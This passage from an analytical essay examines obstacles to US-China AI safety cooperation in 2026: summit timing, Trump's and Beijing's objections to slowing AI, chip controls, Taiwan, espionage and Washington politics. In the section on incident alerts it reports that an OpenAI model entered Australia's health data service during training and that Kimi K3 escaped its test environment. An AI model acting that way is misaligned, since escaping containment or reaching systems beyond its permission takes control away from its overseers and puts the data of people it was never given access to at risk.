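Shocks do not explain everything either, since the nuclear statement of 2024 followed no comparable AI incident. One could also argue that the talks did track the gap if it is measured in percent, because Bloomberg Intelligence's figure fell sharply between May and September 2026.

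The timing of summits fits the results almost as well as the shocks do. Nearly every result came at or shortly before a summit, and trade would probably have brought Trump and Xi together in 2026 even if no AI system had misbehaved. American and Chinese presidents met six times in these three years, and every meeting except Busan produced something on AI. Any condition missing only at Busan would therefore seem to explain the results. If an irrelevant condition was missing at just one of the six summits, there is a one-in-six chance that it was Busan, and with dozens of conditions to choose from, some would probably fit by chance. Seven rounds of talks are too few to show whether the shocks or the summits mattered more.

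### Trump's reasons for refusing

As the September summit ended, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes his explanation: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at one to two years and said China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind.

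This is direct evidence that a leader who feels comfortably ahead sees less reason to cooperate, as the near-equality view predicts. It also counts against the hope that a country with a longer lead would use it to be more cautious, because Trump believed the US was a year ahead and still refused to slow down. With a lead that long, American companies could work at half speed for six months and still be nine months ahead.

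Bessent had given nearly the opposite reason on 8 September. "We can't pause," he said, "because the Chinese won't pause." This worry about being overtaken makes sense only if China is fairly close. If both reasons are accepted, the United States should not slow down whatever the size of its lead, because cooperation is unnecessary when the lead is long and dangerous when it is short.

Politicians may also use an argument to justify something they want for other reasons. Trump dislikes international regulation in general. He told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, and he repeated the objection in Shenzhen. He would have this reason to refuse an agreement even if China caught up.

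Trump's estimate of the lead was also two to four times as long as most measurements suggest. Chinese progress can change his mind only if he notices it, and a dramatic release might do more than several months of steady improvement in test scores. Despite his confidence, he approved the incident channel, which does not reduce the American lead.

### Beijing's objection to slowing down

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. Xi sounded more cautious. Standing next to Trump, he said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

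However, neither Xi's words nor China's support for the dialogue amounts to an offer to slow down. The Chinese commerce ministry had already condemned Amodei's plan for pacing. Prominent Chinese scientists rejected the idea again in early December, after Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published new calls for caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports their remarks at a forum in Hong Kong. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else. Gao would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals.

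Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, did not want powerful people with vested interests to set the pace, and proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, said AI had already begun to improve itself but still preferred other safeguards to a slowdown. These scientists evidently know about the danger that worries Amodei.

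None of them speaks for the Chinese government, and none said they hold their position because China is behind the United States. Their position suits a country that is catching up, but Trump says similar things about the United States, which is ahead. It is therefore weak evidence about how China would behave if it caught up, but better evidence about which agreements China might accept. Gong's aviation model, for example, would go further than the present incident channel, because aviation authorities collect reports of near misses as well as crashes.

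The two governments also disagree about where to negotiate. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomed further talks with Washington in September but said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Trump administration is much more willing to accept a private dialogue with Beijing than rules from the UN.

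### Chip controls and distillation

Chip controls make Beijing doubt that the United States is sincere about safety. Roytburg reports that Xi's main requests in September included looser controls. Instead, the US Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

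Distillation makes Washington distrust Beijing in turn. American officials who believe Chinese companies are copying American models will hesitate to share anything technical with them, including testing methods. The US Treasury has also sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry said on 1 December that the accusation had no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*.

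On the same day in Washington, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, denied that the United States was pursuing the "strangulation of China". The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that he still insisted on a favourable balance of power in Asia. His denial is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials while the United States keeps tightening its controls.

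In May Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested discussing chips in separate meetings so that the subject would not spoil the atmosphere of the AI talks. The two governments have done nearly the opposite by making the AI dialogue part of their trade negotiations. One advantage is that Bessent and He already meet often and can speak for their presidents. But a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could now interrupt the AI dialogue too. Sky News Arabia reports that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 and that Washington accuses Beijing of breaking its promise on rare earths.

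China's rise makes this obstacle worse for now. As Chinese models improve, American politicians have more reason to fear that each chip sold to China will help it overtake the United States. Trump said in November that exporting advanced chips had let other countries catch up. The obstacle would shrink only if China could make enough good chips itself, because the controls would then achieve little. Chinese companies have ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they may buy under licence. Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own supply, but that it is probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

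### Taiwan

A dispute over Taiwan can end talks about other subjects. Beijing cancelled several military meetings and suspended climate talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. It also ended the nuclear talks in 2024, citing arms sales to Taiwan.

This is a particular problem for an incident channel, which is most valuable in a crisis, when Beijing may be least willing to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

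Contact between the two armed forces has since improved. In September 2026 the Chinese general whose command covers the Taiwan Strait met Admiral Samuel Paparo, a senior American commander, in Canada. The two sides then held talks in Washington in early November on crisis communication and in Shanghai later that month on encounters at sea.

China's scientific rise has left the dispute over Taiwan largely unchanged as an obstacle. Beijing claimed Taiwan when Chinese science was weak, and a better AI model would not settle that claim. Taiwan's chip factories give both countries another reason to care about the island, but the factories would matter whichever country led in AI.

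### Spying

Information that makes AI safer can also help a foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, former American officials argued that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument might persuade sceptics in Congress, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to disclose as little as possible.

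Suspicion increased in November after reports of alleged Chinese spying connected with Nvidia. China called the allegations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets. Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss the matter in Shenzhen. Even so, the economist Guo Shan told CNA that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks.

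China's rise worsens the fear of spying on both sides. When Chinese laboratories were far behind, American visitors could learn little from them about building AI. Now those laboratories have valuable methods to protect, and Americans have more to fear from a rival that could quickly use a stolen idea. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive.

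### When to send an alert

The two governments agreed to an incident channel but did not say publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted this when the White House announced the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what a country should do after receiving an alert.

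Two cases from 2026 show why it is difficult to define which incidents governments must report. In June, an OpenAI model entered the Australian health data service during a training exercise, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached any patient's records. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment. Governments would not have to report either case if the definition covered only serious damage. Expanding it to any loss of control would include both, but companies might then have to disclose many similar events that harmed nobody.

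Sun Bingyan, of the University of International Relations in Beijing, said in ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that the two sides must decide which problems are safety risks and which are matters for regulating research and development before they can settle which incidents to report promptly. Otherwise, a government that receives an alert may not know whether it is a warning, an excuse or an admission.

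The two armed forces have written rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and officers meet to review how well both sides followed them, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This is a better model than the AI channel, which has no such rules yet. Even experienced negotiators can take a long time to work out the details. In November the two militaries were still working on the crisis memorandum promised in September, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

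China's rise makes this obstacle slightly easier to overcome. If only American AI agents could break into foreign systems, American companies would have to make most of the embarrassing disclosures. As Chinese agents become more capable, both countries will have incidents to report and damage to fear. The technical work of defining an incident remains the same, though China's many AI researchers should help with it.

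The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in a November 2026 Caixin article that the talks should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. The two governments would then have to agree on a release standard as well as a definition, and such a standard could delay a product.

### Politics in Washington

Much of the progress in 2026 depended on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would "never have a problem" while both were in charge, according to CNA. But Trump has less control than he had in May. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and his officials disagree about China. Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Guo thinks Beijing no longer knows whom in Washington to talk to.

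William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more retaliation between the two countries once the new Congress meets in January. One bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit says the bill is probably "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

The new Congress might also be more eager to restrain AI at home. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban artificial superintelligence, according to VOA. Congress could therefore support limits on American companies while making it harder for the president to offer China anything in return for adopting similar limits.

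China's rise probably makes American politics a greater obstacle, because opponents can more easily accuse a politician who favours limits of helping a rival when that rival is strong. But China's rise did not cause the dispute between Bessent and the Commerce Department, and elections would change American policy even if China were years behind. The Biden administration's AI talks did not continue after the presidency changed in 2025. Beijing sees Trump as a check on people in Washington who are more hostile to China, according to Lee, so it has a reason to settle what it can while he is in office.
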